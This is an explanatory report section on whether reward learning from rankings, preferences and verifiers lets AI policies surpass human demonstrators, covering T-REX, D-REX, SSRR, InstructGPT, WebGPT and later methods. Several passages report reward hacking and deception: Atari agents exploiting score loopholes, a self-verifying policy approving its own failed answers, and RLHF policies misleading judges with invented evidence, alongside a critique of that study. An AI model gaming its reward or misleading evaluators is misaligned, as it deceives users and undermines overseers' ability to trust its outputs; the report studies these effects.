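With the true ranking, T-REX outscored both the best demonstration and the clone in seven of the eight games. But the clone was a weak baseline, since it inferred the demonstrator's actions from the screen and scored below the average demonstration in every game. Each score is also an average from the best of three training runs.

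With the workers' labels, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five games. Label accuracy predicted success poorly. In Beam Rider, labels that were 63% accurate worked as well as a perfect ranking, while in Hero T-REX failed with both the workers' labels and a perfect ranking. Label errors most clearly hurt performance in Enduro, where the score fell from 587 to almost zero.

The agent's very high Q\*bert scores are misleading because they do not show that the learned reward was accurate. The reward predicted the true score poorly for play better than the demonstrations. The agent instead found a repeatable way to score points by luring an enemy called Coily off the edge of the pyramid, which none of the demonstrations showed.

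Brown and colleagues also used demonstrations by human novices in five games, again ranking the demonstrations by true score. T-REX beat the best novice in Q\*bert (6,869 against 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). It scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge and 551 in Ms Pacman, where the novices averaged 818. Both games, like Hero, involve finding a way through a maze while pursuing several objectives.

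### Varying the demonstrations' quality

The most direct test of how demonstration quality affects T-REX used three simulated robots, whose task was to move forward as far as possible. Brown and colleagues recorded an agent at intervals while it learned the task, and gave T-REX only the worst recordings at first, then progressively better ones. The last column shows T-REX's improvement over the best demonstration as a share of the improvement achieved by an agent trained on the true reward.

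| Robot | Number of demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX | Agent trained on true reward | Room for improvement used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 199.1 | 18% |
| HalfCheetah | 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 199.1 | 11% |
| HalfCheetah | 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 199.1 | 49% |
| Hopper | 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 15.9 | 93% |
| Hopper | 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 15.9 | 45% |
| Hopper | 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 15.9 | 98% |
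| Ant | 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 182.2 | 2% |
| Ant | 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 182.2 | none |

Worse demonstrations left more room for improvement but didn't reliably lead to larger gains. HalfCheetah's largest gain in distance, about 54 units, came with the best set of demonstrations, which left the least room. This fits the idea that better demonstrations can teach a more useful reward. But each better set also contained more demonstrations, so the experiment can't separate the effect of their quality from the effect of their number.

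The Ant results show that room to improve on the demonstrations isn't enough for T-REX to do well. The agent trained on the true reward went about 128 units further than the best demonstration in the larger set, but T-REX covered only 7.3 units, while a clone covered 26.6. The learned reward correlated less with the true reward on Ant than on the other robots.

In these tasks, Brown and colleagues added a hand-written penalty for large joint forces, taken from the benchmark, to the reward that T-REX learned. They found that the penalty alone doesn't make the robots move forward, so the rankings must have contributed, but they don't report how well T-REX performs without the penalty.

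To test how T-REX handles ranking errors, they repeatedly swapped neighbouring demonstrations on Hopper. T-REX coped well until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. This is a fairly gentle test, because swapping neighbours mostly confuses demonstrations of similar quality. They also ranked the demonstrations by when the learning agent had made them, with later ones higher. This worked about as well as the true ranking on most of the sets, so watching a learner improve can sometimes replace explicit judgements.

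### D-REX and automatic rankings

D-REX removes the need for a ranking by adding random actions to a clone and treating its less noisy runs as better. The rest of the method is the same as T-REX. Brown and colleagues tested it with one recording for each robot task and ten for each Atari game, from which they generated 100 noisy runs per task.

On Hopper, D-REX averaged 2,072 points, 77% above the best demonstration. On HalfCheetah, it averaged 973, 418% above the best demonstration. It also beat the best demonstration in every Atari game except Pong. In five of the seven Atari games, even the worst of the trained agent's 20 plays scored higher than the best demonstration, so those wins don't depend on a few lucky plays.

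D-REX's results have several weaknesses. Its performance on Hopper was erratic, with a standard deviation of 1,574, and GAIL, which only tries to imitate the demonstrator, scored higher, at 2,700. In Pong, D-REX averaged −9.5, well below both the average demonstration and the behavioral cloning policy. In Q\*bert, it scored 22,544 by exploiting a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points.

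The results also come from the best of three training runs, which Brown and colleagues chose by true score. Someone without the true reward couldn't choose this way. If the average scores of different runs are normally distributed, the best of three will on average be 0.85 standard deviations above the typical run. The clone and GAIL got the same advantage, so this mainly affects the comparison with the demonstrator.

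The method also relies on some human knowledge. In some games, agents stayed at the start screen and collected a small learned reward for doing nothing. The researchers fixed this by adding four recordings of an idle player and ranking them last.

### How much comes from staying alive

In many Atari games, a player who survives longer scores more. D-REX maps its learned reward to the range from 0 to 1 before training an Atari agent, so the agent earns a positive reward for every extra step it plays. The agents may therefore have learned little more than how to stay alive. To check, Brown and colleagues trained other agents on a constant reward of 1 per step.

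| Game | Best demonstration | Clone | Constant reward | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,269 | 5,584 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 69 | 95 |
| Enduro | 134 | 83 | 0 | 248 |
| Pong | 14 | 8.6 | −5.3 | −9.5 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 17,074 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 1 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 427 | 624 | 1,123 |

D-REX did better than the constant reward in six of the seven games, so it learned more than a reward for staying alive. But the constant reward, which uses no demonstrations, also beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert. Beating the demonstrator in those games is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned the demonstrator's goal. Beating the demonstrator in Enduro and Seaquest is better evidence, because an agent can survive indefinitely in those games without playing.

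The constant reward works because dying ends the game. Earlier in the report, a constant bonus caused a problem for the charging robot by making it avoid the dock. T-REX uses the same squeezing step on Atari, so part of its success in Beam Rider and Q\*bert may have the same cause. Christiano and colleagues and later Ibarz and colleagues avoided this by hiding the ends of games from their agents.

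### SSRR and the size of the differences

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, criticise D-REX for using only the order of the noise levels. Suppose three runs have increasing amounts of noise and learned totals of r₁, r₂ and r₃. If r₁ and r₃ stay fixed, D-REX's training objective chooses r₂ to minimise

−log σ(r₁ − r₂) − log σ(r₂ − r₃),

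with σ as in the DPO formula. The two terms are symmetric, so the best r₂ is exactly halfway between r₁ and r₃. The answer is the same whether the middle run has 50% noise or 1%, even though a run with 1% noise should be almost as good as one with none.

The problem is somewhat less severe than the proof implies, because the proof lets each run's total reward take any value. In D-REX, a network adds up rewards for the states in each run, so two runs with nearly the same states get nearly the same total. In the robot tasks, D-REX also discards pairs of noisy runs whose noise levels differ by less than 0.3.

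Chen and colleagues replace the ranking with an estimate of how much damage the noise does. Their method, SSRR, has four stages.

1. It trains a policy and a rough initial reward with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a relative of GAIL.
2. It adds varying amounts of noise to the policy and scores the resulting runs with the initial reward.
3. It fits an S-shaped curve to those scores, s(η) = c/(1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀, where η is the noise level and the other letters are constants to estimate.
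4. It fits a new reward that gives each run a total close to the curve's value, and trains a final policy on it.

For example, suppose runs with 0%, 20% and 40% noise score about 100, 90 and 30. For the 20% run, D-REX's objective favours a total reward of 65, halfway between the other two scores, while SSRR's target is 90.

In tests on five Atari games and five robot tasks, S-shaped curves explained 99.6% of the variation in performance on average, compared with 81.2% for the relationship that Chen and colleagues attribute to D-REX. However, these tests added noise to fully trained policies, not to imitators of mediocre demonstrators. The curve also describes only behaviour worse than the initial policy's, so the new reward still has to extrapolate to anything better.

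SSRR's other change is to add noise during the AIRL stage (Noisy-AIRL), so that the initial reward is trained on bad behaviour too. Chen and colleagues tested both ways of fitting the reward on noisy runs from three sources. The table gives the correlation between learned and true returns, averaged over five trials, with SSRR first and D-REX second.

| Source of noisy runs | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Ant |
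|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 0.883 / 0.845 | −0.050 / −0.023 | 0.649 / 0.621 |
| AIRL | 0.917 / 0.895 | 0.813 / 0.797 | 0.615 / 0.335 |
| Noisy-AIRL | 0.941 / 0.860 | 0.940 / 0.880 | 0.970 / 0.199 |

D-REX normally uses a clone, so its correlations in this test are 0.845, −0.023 and 0.621. The paper's introduction instead lists 0.854, 0.797 and 0.621. The 0.854 is probably a typo, and 0.797 is the correlation for D-REX with runs from AIRL.

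On Hopper, the results depended almost entirely on the source of the runs. SSRR and D-REX both failed with runs from a clone and did well with runs from Noisy-AIRL. On Ant, the results depended on the combination of method and source, since the same Noisy-AIRL runs gave the best reward with SSRR and the worst with D-REX.

Chen and colleagues also changed the Hopper and Ant tasks so that falling no longer ended an attempt. They explain that when falling does end an attempt, the return depends mostly on how long the robot stays up, so any positive constant reward would correlate almost perfectly with the return. D-REX's near-zero correlation on the changed Hopper task suggests that part of its original 77% gain may have come from learning not to fall. GAIL's strong result on Hopper could have a similar explanation.

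SSRR's policies were much better than D-REX's. The percentages are improvements over the average demonstration.

| Robot | Average demonstration | D-REX | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,619 (+49%) | 2,853 (+163%) |
| Hopper | 1,130 | 1,574 (+39%) | 3,298 (+192%) |
| Ant | 1,157 | 2,185 (+89%) | 3,944 (+241%) |

The introduction's figures also differ from those in the table. It gives a gain of 141% for SSRR on Ant and swaps D-REX's gains on Hopper and Ant. The scores and the 199% average improvement that the paper reports for SSRR both support the table's percentages.

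Both methods beat the best demonstration on every robot, but the comparison doesn't include a cloned policy. For each method, Chen and colleagues trained the policy on whichever of five learned rewards correlated most strongly with the true one, a choice that again requires knowing the true reward.

### A real robot playing table tennis

Most of this evidence comes from simulations, but Chen and colleagues also taught a real robot arm to hit a table-tennis ball with topspin. A person guided the arm through five deliberately mediocre strokes. The SSRR policy then returned the ball an average of 32% faster than the demonstrations did.

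Chen and colleagues also claim 40% more topspin, but their measure of it, the ball's downward acceleration, rose by only 14%. Gravity accounts for some of that acceleration, so the part due to spin could have grown by more. If spin caused about a third of the original acceleration, a 40% increase in that part would roughly match the 14% rise, but the paper doesn't separate the effects of spin and gravity.

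These figures cover only ten successful strokes by the robot, and its success rate was 75%. If a miss counts as zero, its average return speed drops to about 121 pixels per second, roughly the same as the demonstrations' 123. The policy clearly learned a faster stroke, but whether it plays better depends on how much a miss matters and on how often the demonstrator would miss, which Chen and colleagues don't report. The policy did outperform AIRL, an imitation method that succeeded only 20% of the time and hit the ball more slowly.

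### Later ways to use imperfect demonstrations

More recent methods use comparisons to improve the set of demonstrations, or combine several kinds of feedback in one reward. PAIL, from *Limited Preference Aided Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* (2024), takes the first approach. It fits a reward to a limited number of comparisons, then uses that reward to give better demonstrations more weight and to add the learner's own best attempts to the collection. The learner imitates this collection as it improves, so an error in the reward can do harm by letting in bad attempts.

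LEOPARD, the method Brown, Ek and Mullins introduced in their 2025 paper on mixed demonstrations, expresses both comparisons and demonstrations as statements that some attempts are better than others, and fits one reward to all of them. It can also use examples of what not to do. Brown, Ek and Mullins found that combining types of feedback was often better than relying on one, which agrees with Ibarz and colleagues' results.

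*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) tries to surpass demonstrations without first learning a single reward function. It assumes that people often stop at behaviour they find acceptable, such as a slow but safe landing of a spacecraft. The learner aims to exceed the demonstrator's standard by a margin, including on demonstrations it hasn't seen. This avoids the reward error in the bound, but exceeding the standard doesn't guarantee a higher true return if the standard leaves out something important.

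### Which condition did each experiment test?

T-REX's ranking tests come closest to varying reward accuracy alone. They keep the demonstrations fixed and change only the labels, so the collapse in performance on Enduro with the workers' labels must come from label errors or from chance differences between training runs. Brown and colleagues report how accurate the labels were, but not how much the change in labels affected each learned reward. Chen and colleagues measured the rewards' accuracy in six combinations of method and data, but they report only one policy per method on each robot.

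Only T-REX's robot tests deliberately varied the quality of the demonstrations. But the learned reward changed along with the demonstrations, so we can't tell how much of the result was due to worse demonstrations leaving more room for improvement. A cleaner experiment would use equally large sets of good and bad demonstrations and train policies on rewards with the same error in both cases.

The demonstrator gap is the easiest part of the bound to estimate. In T-REX's robot experiments, the agent trained on the true reward can stand in for the best policy. But none of these papers, including the D-REX paper that contains the theorem, reports the largest reward error or the optimisation shortfall. Correlations can't replace the largest error, partly because they ignore the reward's scale.

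The cleaner bound starts from the difference between the best policy's learned return and the trained policy's. Experimenters could have estimated this with little extra work by using the learned reward to score runs from both the agent trained on the true reward and the agent trained on the learned one. If the second agent earns more learned reward but less true reward, the learned reward is at fault and better optimisation won't help, as was the case with Tien and colleagues' robots.

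Ibarz and colleagues came close to making this measurement when they froze the final reward from successful runs and trained new agents on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the learned return kept rising while the game score fell sharply, so those failures came from reward error rather than poor optimisation. The same rewards had worked for the original agents, but new comparisons could correct those agents' exploits during training.

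## Language models against human-written answers

Unlike video games, summaries and advice have no score, so researchers usually ask people to choose between answers to train and test language models. A model that beats human writers in such a test may have learned to write better answers or to write what judges tend to pick.

### The usual three steps

Developers who use reinforcement learning from human feedback usually work as follows.

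1. People write model answers, and engineers train a clone on them by supervised fine-tuning.
2. People compare pairs of the model's answers, and engineers fit a reward model to their choices.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the clone to earn more learned reward, while a penalty holds the policy near the clone.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave each answer y to a prompt x the reward

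r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where r is the reward model's score, π is the policy in training and π₀ is the clone. β sets the strength of the penalty, which on average equals β times the KL divergence between the two policies.

The reward model's score arrives once, at the end of the answer, and there is no discounting. We can therefore treat a whole answer as a single action, which removes the factor 1/(1 − γ) from the cleaner bound. The policy is sure to beat the average human-written answer if

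demonstrator gap > optimisation shortfall + (e_max − e_min).

As before, only the spread of the errors matters, in this case among answers to the same prompt.

The demonstrator gap depends on the human writers in step 1 and is large if they write poor answers. Step 2 determines the reward error, and step 3 determines the optimisation shortfall. The penalty increases this shortfall by design, because it keeps the policy away from some answers with a high learned reward. But it also keeps the policy among answers like those that judges have compared, where the reward model is more likely to be right.

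Suppose the clone gives a dull answer half the time, a good answer 49% of the time and a confident falsehood 1% of the time. The true rewards for these answers are 0, 1 and −1, but the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3, so it is wrong only about the falsehood. The policy that maximises the penalised reward gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

| Penalty | Good answer | Falsehood | Average true reward |
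|---|---|---|---|
| Clone, before optimisation | 49% | 1% | 0.48 |
| β = 2 | 60% | 3% | 0.56 |
| β = 1 | 66% | 10% | 0.56 |
| β = 0.5 | 44% | 49% | −0.05 |

If the human writers also average 0.48, the policy beats them with the two stronger penalties and does much worse with the weakest. The bound gives no guarantee in any of these cases, because the error spans 4 points and the gap is only 0.52. The penalty helps by making the one badly scored answer rare, which a worst-case bound can't reflect.

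### Early tests against human writers

OpenAI researchers ran three influential early studies. In one, Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using the summaries that users had written of their own posts as demonstrations. Hired judges compared about 65,000 pairs of summaries.

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained models to answer questions using a text-based web browser. They collected about 6,000 demonstrations from people using the same browser, and about 21,500 comparisons. Their best system used best-of-64 sampling from the model trained on the demonstrations.

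*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) applied the three steps to a much wider range of requests to produce InstructGPT. A team of 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations and ranked the models' answers.

| Study | Policy | Compared with | How often judges preferred the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Clone, about 13 billion parameters | Reddit users' summaries | 43% |
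| Stiennon and colleagues | Preference-trained, 1.3 billion | Reddit users' summaries | 61% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Preference-trained, 6.7 billion | Reddit users' summaries | About 70%, or 65% after adjusting for length |
| Nakano and colleagues | Best of 64 | Human demonstrators' answers | 56% |
| Nakano and colleagues | Best of 64 | Clone | 68% |
| Nakano and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Clone | 58% |
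| Ouyang and colleagues | InstructGPT | Clone | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | InstructGPT | GPT-3 with examples in the prompt | 71% |

The Reddit summaries were easy to improve on. Their writers had not seen the researchers' criteria, and judges gave only 23% of the summaries the top mark of 7 for overall quality. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate them earned the top mark 20% of the time, compared with 45% for the preference-trained model of the same size.

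A clone can also beat weak human-written text without any preference data. Stiennon and colleagues found that a supervised model sampled at low temperature surpassed the reference summaries of a news dataset, partly by copying from the articles. Judges also preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary. A preference-trained model's win over human-written text is therefore poor evidence for preference learning unless the clone loses the same comparison, as it did on Reddit posts.

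The Reddit study doesn't show whether better demonstrations would have worked as well as comparisons. Judges and researchers spent thousands of hours on the comparisons, and Stiennon and colleagues didn't have the resources to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations to train a stronger imitation model.

WebGPT's answers were compared with those of better demonstrators, who had the same browser as the model and instructions that stressed nearly the same criteria as the judges' instructions. Its 56% win rate is narrow, so the advantage is small, but it is more meaningful than a higher win rate against casual Reddit summaries.

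Nakano and colleagues remark that imitation alone wouldn't be expected to win more than 50% of comparisons with the demonstrators, unless the clone was less noisy than they were. This can be roughly checked with the Bradley–Terry model, under which a win rate of p corresponds to a reward lead of ln(p/(1 − p)). The best-of-64 system led the demonstrators by 0.24 and the clone by 0.75, so the clone would trail the demonstrators by 0.51 and win about 37% of comparisons with them. Selection by the reward model apparently raised the win rate against the demonstrators from below 50% to above it.

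Each doubling of the demonstrations raised the clone's score by about 0.13 on the same scale. If that trend continued, making up the difference of 0.75 would take nearly six doublings, or more than fifty times as many demonstrations. Nakano and colleagues also report that carefully tuning the clone's settings closed much of the difference they had first seen between the clone and the policy trained by reinforcement learning.

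The best-of-64 system made 64 attempts at each question, an advantage no demonstrator had. It could visit many more websites and evaluate what it found with hindsight. Part of its win therefore came from extra computation, though the extra attempts helped only because the system had a reward to choose among them.

InstructGPT is often cited as a success for learning from preferences, and its 73% win rate against the clone supports that. The main comparisons are with other models, though, so they don't show whether InstructGPT writes better answers than the contractors who taught it.

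### Rewards from the demonstrations themselves

Recent work has also compared new training methods with cloning rather than with human writers. *RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) uses demonstrations to score the model's own answers. For each prompt, the model writes eight answers, and an embedding model converts each answer and the demonstration into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Each answer's reward is the cosine of the angle between its vector and the demonstration's, so an answer that means the same as the demonstration scores close to 1.

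This reward gives credit for a good paraphrase, while cloning trains the model to predict the demonstrator's exact words. The model also trains on its own answers, which cloning doesn't allow. With Qwen-7B, an open model, RLSR had a win rate of 26.3% on AlpacaEval, an automatic test of open-ended instruction-following, compared with 21.0% for the clone. Cloning followed by RLSR reached 30.7%.

RLSR cannot reward an answer for improving on the demonstration, though. An answer gets the highest possible score when its embedding matches the demonstration's, and an answer that corrects the demonstrator's mistake will usually score lower than one that repeats it. The reward is therefore least accurate for answers that are better than the demonstrator's. The smaller of the two embedding models also processes only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so any later text has no effect on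 its reward.

RLSR's advantage over cloning also varied by task. When trained on the TULU dataset, the clones of all three base models did better than RLSR on a coding test. Cloning lowered Qwen-7B's score on a maths test from 25.0% to 20.0%, while RLSR left it at 24% to 25%. Wang and colleagues used one learning rate for all their clones but adjusted RLSR's for each family of models, so better-tuned clones might have done better.

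### A verifier against a stronger model's answers

A learner can avoid this ceiling if its reward comes from requirements in the prompt instead of from a model answer. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. For a request to write three bullet points about Paris without using the word "travel", the questions are whether there are exactly three bullet points, whether each is about Paris and whether the forbidden word is absent. Another language model, the verifier, answers the questions, and the reward is the share of yes answers.

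They trained a 7-billion-parameter model in this way, using a 20-billion-parameter verifier. They also cloned the answers of a 120-billion-parameter model. IFEval tests whether answers follow precise instructions, and the other two columns are maths tests that neither method trained for.

| Training | IFEval | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 87.6% | 35.7% |
| Cloning the 120-billion-parameter model | 81.9% | 83.6% | 31.8% |
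| Reinforcement learning with the 20-billion-parameter verifier | 84.2% | 89.6% | 39.3% |

The policy trained with the verifier beat the clone on all three tests, even though the clone learned from a much larger model. But DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, had written the checklists. When the 7-billion-parameter model wrote its own checklists, training with the 20-billion-parameter verifier raised its IFEval score to only 75.1% after 200 steps, well below the clone's 81.9%. With DeepSeek-R1's checklists, it scored 82.4% at the same point. The experiment therefore doesn't cleanly compare a small judge with a large demonstrator, and it doesn't test whether the policy beat the demonstrator itself.

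The verifier approved 87.3% of the requirements that answers met and wrongly approved 28.3% of those they didn't meet. If these rates are the same for every answer, the average reward is 0.283 + 0.590 × (share of requirements met). Such errors shrink the differences in average reward between answers but don't change their ranking, as with the rescaled rewards earlier in the report. Errors that depend on the answer are more dangerous because the policy can learn which answers the verifier wrongly approves.

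Partial credit can cause a different kind of error. Suppose a prompt has three requirements, an answer is useful only if it meets all of them, and the reward is the fraction it meets. A policy that meets all three half the time and none otherwise has an average reward of 0.5, while a policy that always meets exactly two averages 0.67 but never gives a useful answer.

Dash and colleagues also tried letting the policy verify its own answers. Without safeguards, it learned to approve almost all of them, and its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 steps. Optimisation is useful only if the learner can't control the reward. Adding labelled examples and a penalty for approving failed answers prevented the collapse, but the best score was only 77.0%, after 100 steps.

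### Learning from both kinds of data at once

In the usual sequence, the reward model learns only from comparisons, and demonstrations affect the result only through the starting policy. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) instead fits one reward to both kinds of data by alternating between two updates.

- The policy trains on the current reward.
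- The reward changes to fit the comparisons better. It also rises for demonstrated answers and falls for answers that the current policy writes.

The second update can correct a reward model that overrates some strange answer, because it lowers that answer's reward once the policy starts giving it. But it also lowers the reward of an answer that is better than the demonstrations. The policy can surpass its demonstrators only if comparisons outweigh this effect.

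Li and colleagues illustrate the trade-off by deriving formulas for a simple case. Suppose a prompt has one good answer and one bad answer, with 100 demonstrations and 100 comparisons. Training in the usual sequence multiplies the odds from the two sources, while joint training averages the proportions.

| Demonstrators who give the good answer | Judges who prefer it | Good answers after the usual sequence | Good answers after joint training |
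|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 82% | 68% |
| 10% | 75% | 25% | 43% |

The usual sequence does better when most demonstrators are right, because agreement between the two sources strengthens the preference. Joint training does better when most are wrong, because it gives the comparisons more influence. In both rows the policy beats the demonstrators, but joint training can never give the good answer more often than the better of its two sources does. Li and colleagues emphasise a different benefit: averaging reduces random error when one kind of data is scarce.

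In their experiments, joint training beat the usual sequence for models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and, across six standard benchmarks, for a 7-billion-parameter model. For the smaller models, another reward model judged the answers, and the demonstrations were 10,000 preferred answers that language models had written. The results support using demonstrations to train the reward, but the experiments don't compare the models with human writers. LEOPARD, described in the last section, is a later method of this kind.

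### Do higher win rates mean better answers?

A win rate measures how often judges prefer an answer, not by how much. If a policy's answers are slightly more helpful than the human-written ones 56% of the time and dangerously wrong the rest, the policy can win the comparison but have a lower average true reward. Ratings such as Stiennon and colleagues' seven-point scale partly address this, but only if judges notice the dangerous errors.

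Biases that judges share with the reward model are harder to detect. Reward models in the Reddit study gave higher scores to longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. The policies learned to write longer summaries, and adjusting for length reduced the largest policy's win rate from about 70% to 65%. That drop is about 0.23 on the Bradley–Terry scale. WebGPT's whole lead over its demonstrators was 0.24, so a bias of similar size could produce that lead without any real improvement.

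Some of the extra length was probably useful, since judges rated the preference-trained summaries especially highly for covering the important points. Stiennon and colleagues found that their judges agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. This is good evidence that the policy learned what the researchers wanted, but not that the researchers would notice every error.

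Hiring new judges helps with the narrower problem of whether a policy has learned only one team's tastes. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original contractors did, so InstructGPT's advantage was not limited to the original team. But new judges can have the same weaknesses as the old ones, such as trusting a confident tone or overlooking a subtle mistake.

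A better check compares people's approval with a separate measure of correctness. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this for two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Judges had three minutes to assess an argument and ten to assess a program. They didn't know whether the work came from the clone or from the policy trained on a learned or simulated human reward.

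For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained one policy with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments, and another with a general reward model fitted to chatbot users' preferences. For the programs, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, to imitate how people checked code in a pilot study.

| | Questions, specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
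|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in judges' approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers became little or no more correct. With the specific reward, judges did worse than chance. The policies supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, and they wrote programs that were harder to read. When Wen and colleagues trained on the true reward instead, correctness improved and the policy's wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the learned reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

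However, these numbers may not describe ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and attributed a significant portion of the findings largely to major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward exploitation. When they fixed the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Until someone repeats the other experiments with corrected code, the table is weak evidence about how often models learn to mislead people or how large the effect is.

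Even with the critique, judges' approval is not a reliable measure of correctness. Nakano and colleagues found that judges struggled to spot subtle fabrications, even though WebGPT's answers came with references. They also warn that the training rewards a model for choosing references that judges will find convincing, even if they don't fairly represent the evidence. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions, WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, more often than GPT-3's but less often than people's. WebGPT's win over the demonstrators is therefore evidence that it gave more appealing answers to everyday questions, but much weaker evidence that those answers were more accurate.

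### When a program can check the answer

For some tasks, a program can replace the human judge. It can compare the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, run a piece of code on a set of tests, or count the bullet points in a list. Researchers call training on such checks *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. If the check matches the true reward exactly, the reward error is zero and the bound becomes

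demonstrator gap > optimisation shortfall.

The learner then doesn't need people who can recognise a good answer, let alone write one. But it must produce some correct answers during training, or the reward gives it nothing to learn from.

IFEval's instructions are all of this kind, so Dash and colleagues could compare learned rewards with an exact one. They used the same starting model and training prompts but varied the checklist writer and the answer checker. These are the IFEval scores after 200 steps.

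| Checklist | Checker | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | 73.9% |
| Written by the policy | 20-billion-parameter model | 75.1% |
| Written by the policy | 120-billion-parameter model | 81.0% |
| Written by DeepSeek-R1 | The starting policy | 73.8% |
| Written by DeepSeek-R1 | 20-billion-parameter model | 82.4% |
| Written by DeepSeek-R1 | 120-billion-parameter model | 84.0% |
| The prompt's true requirements | 20-billion-parameter model | 85.9% |
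| The prompt's true requirements | 120-billion-parameter model | 86.6% |
| The prompt's true requirements | Exact rules | 87.2% |

A better checklist or a better checker improved the policy every time. Little else changed, so this is some of the clearest evidence in the report that a more accurate reward trains a better policy. But it comes from one base model and one kind of task, and for each setting Dash and colleagues report the best result from several learning rates.

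After 500 steps, the policy trained on the exact rules scored 88.9%, compared with 85.0% for the policy trained on the best learned reward. Reward error accounted for this difference of 3 to 4 points. If answers could satisfy every prompt in the test, the 11 points still separating the first policy from 100% came from incomplete optimisation or from difficulty with new prompts.

Demonstrations can be impossible to beat when answers are checked well enough. Wen and colleagues use programming problems that come with reference solutions, and they count a program as correct if it passes all the tests. If the reference solutions also pass all the tests, the demonstrator gap is zero, and a policy can outperform the clone but not the demonstrations.

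Even automatic checks are rarely exact. A program that gives the wrong output for 5% of inputs has a 90% chance of passing two randomly chosen tests, and a 17% chance of passing 34, the average number in that dataset. Optimisation makes this worse because a policy can learn to handle the kinds of input that tests usually cover and neglect the rest.

An exact check can also measure the wrong thing. Dash and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks for two science fiction books with their authors, followed by "Happy Reading!" The rules count the list items and look for the closing phrase, so a response that lists two nonexistent books would pass.
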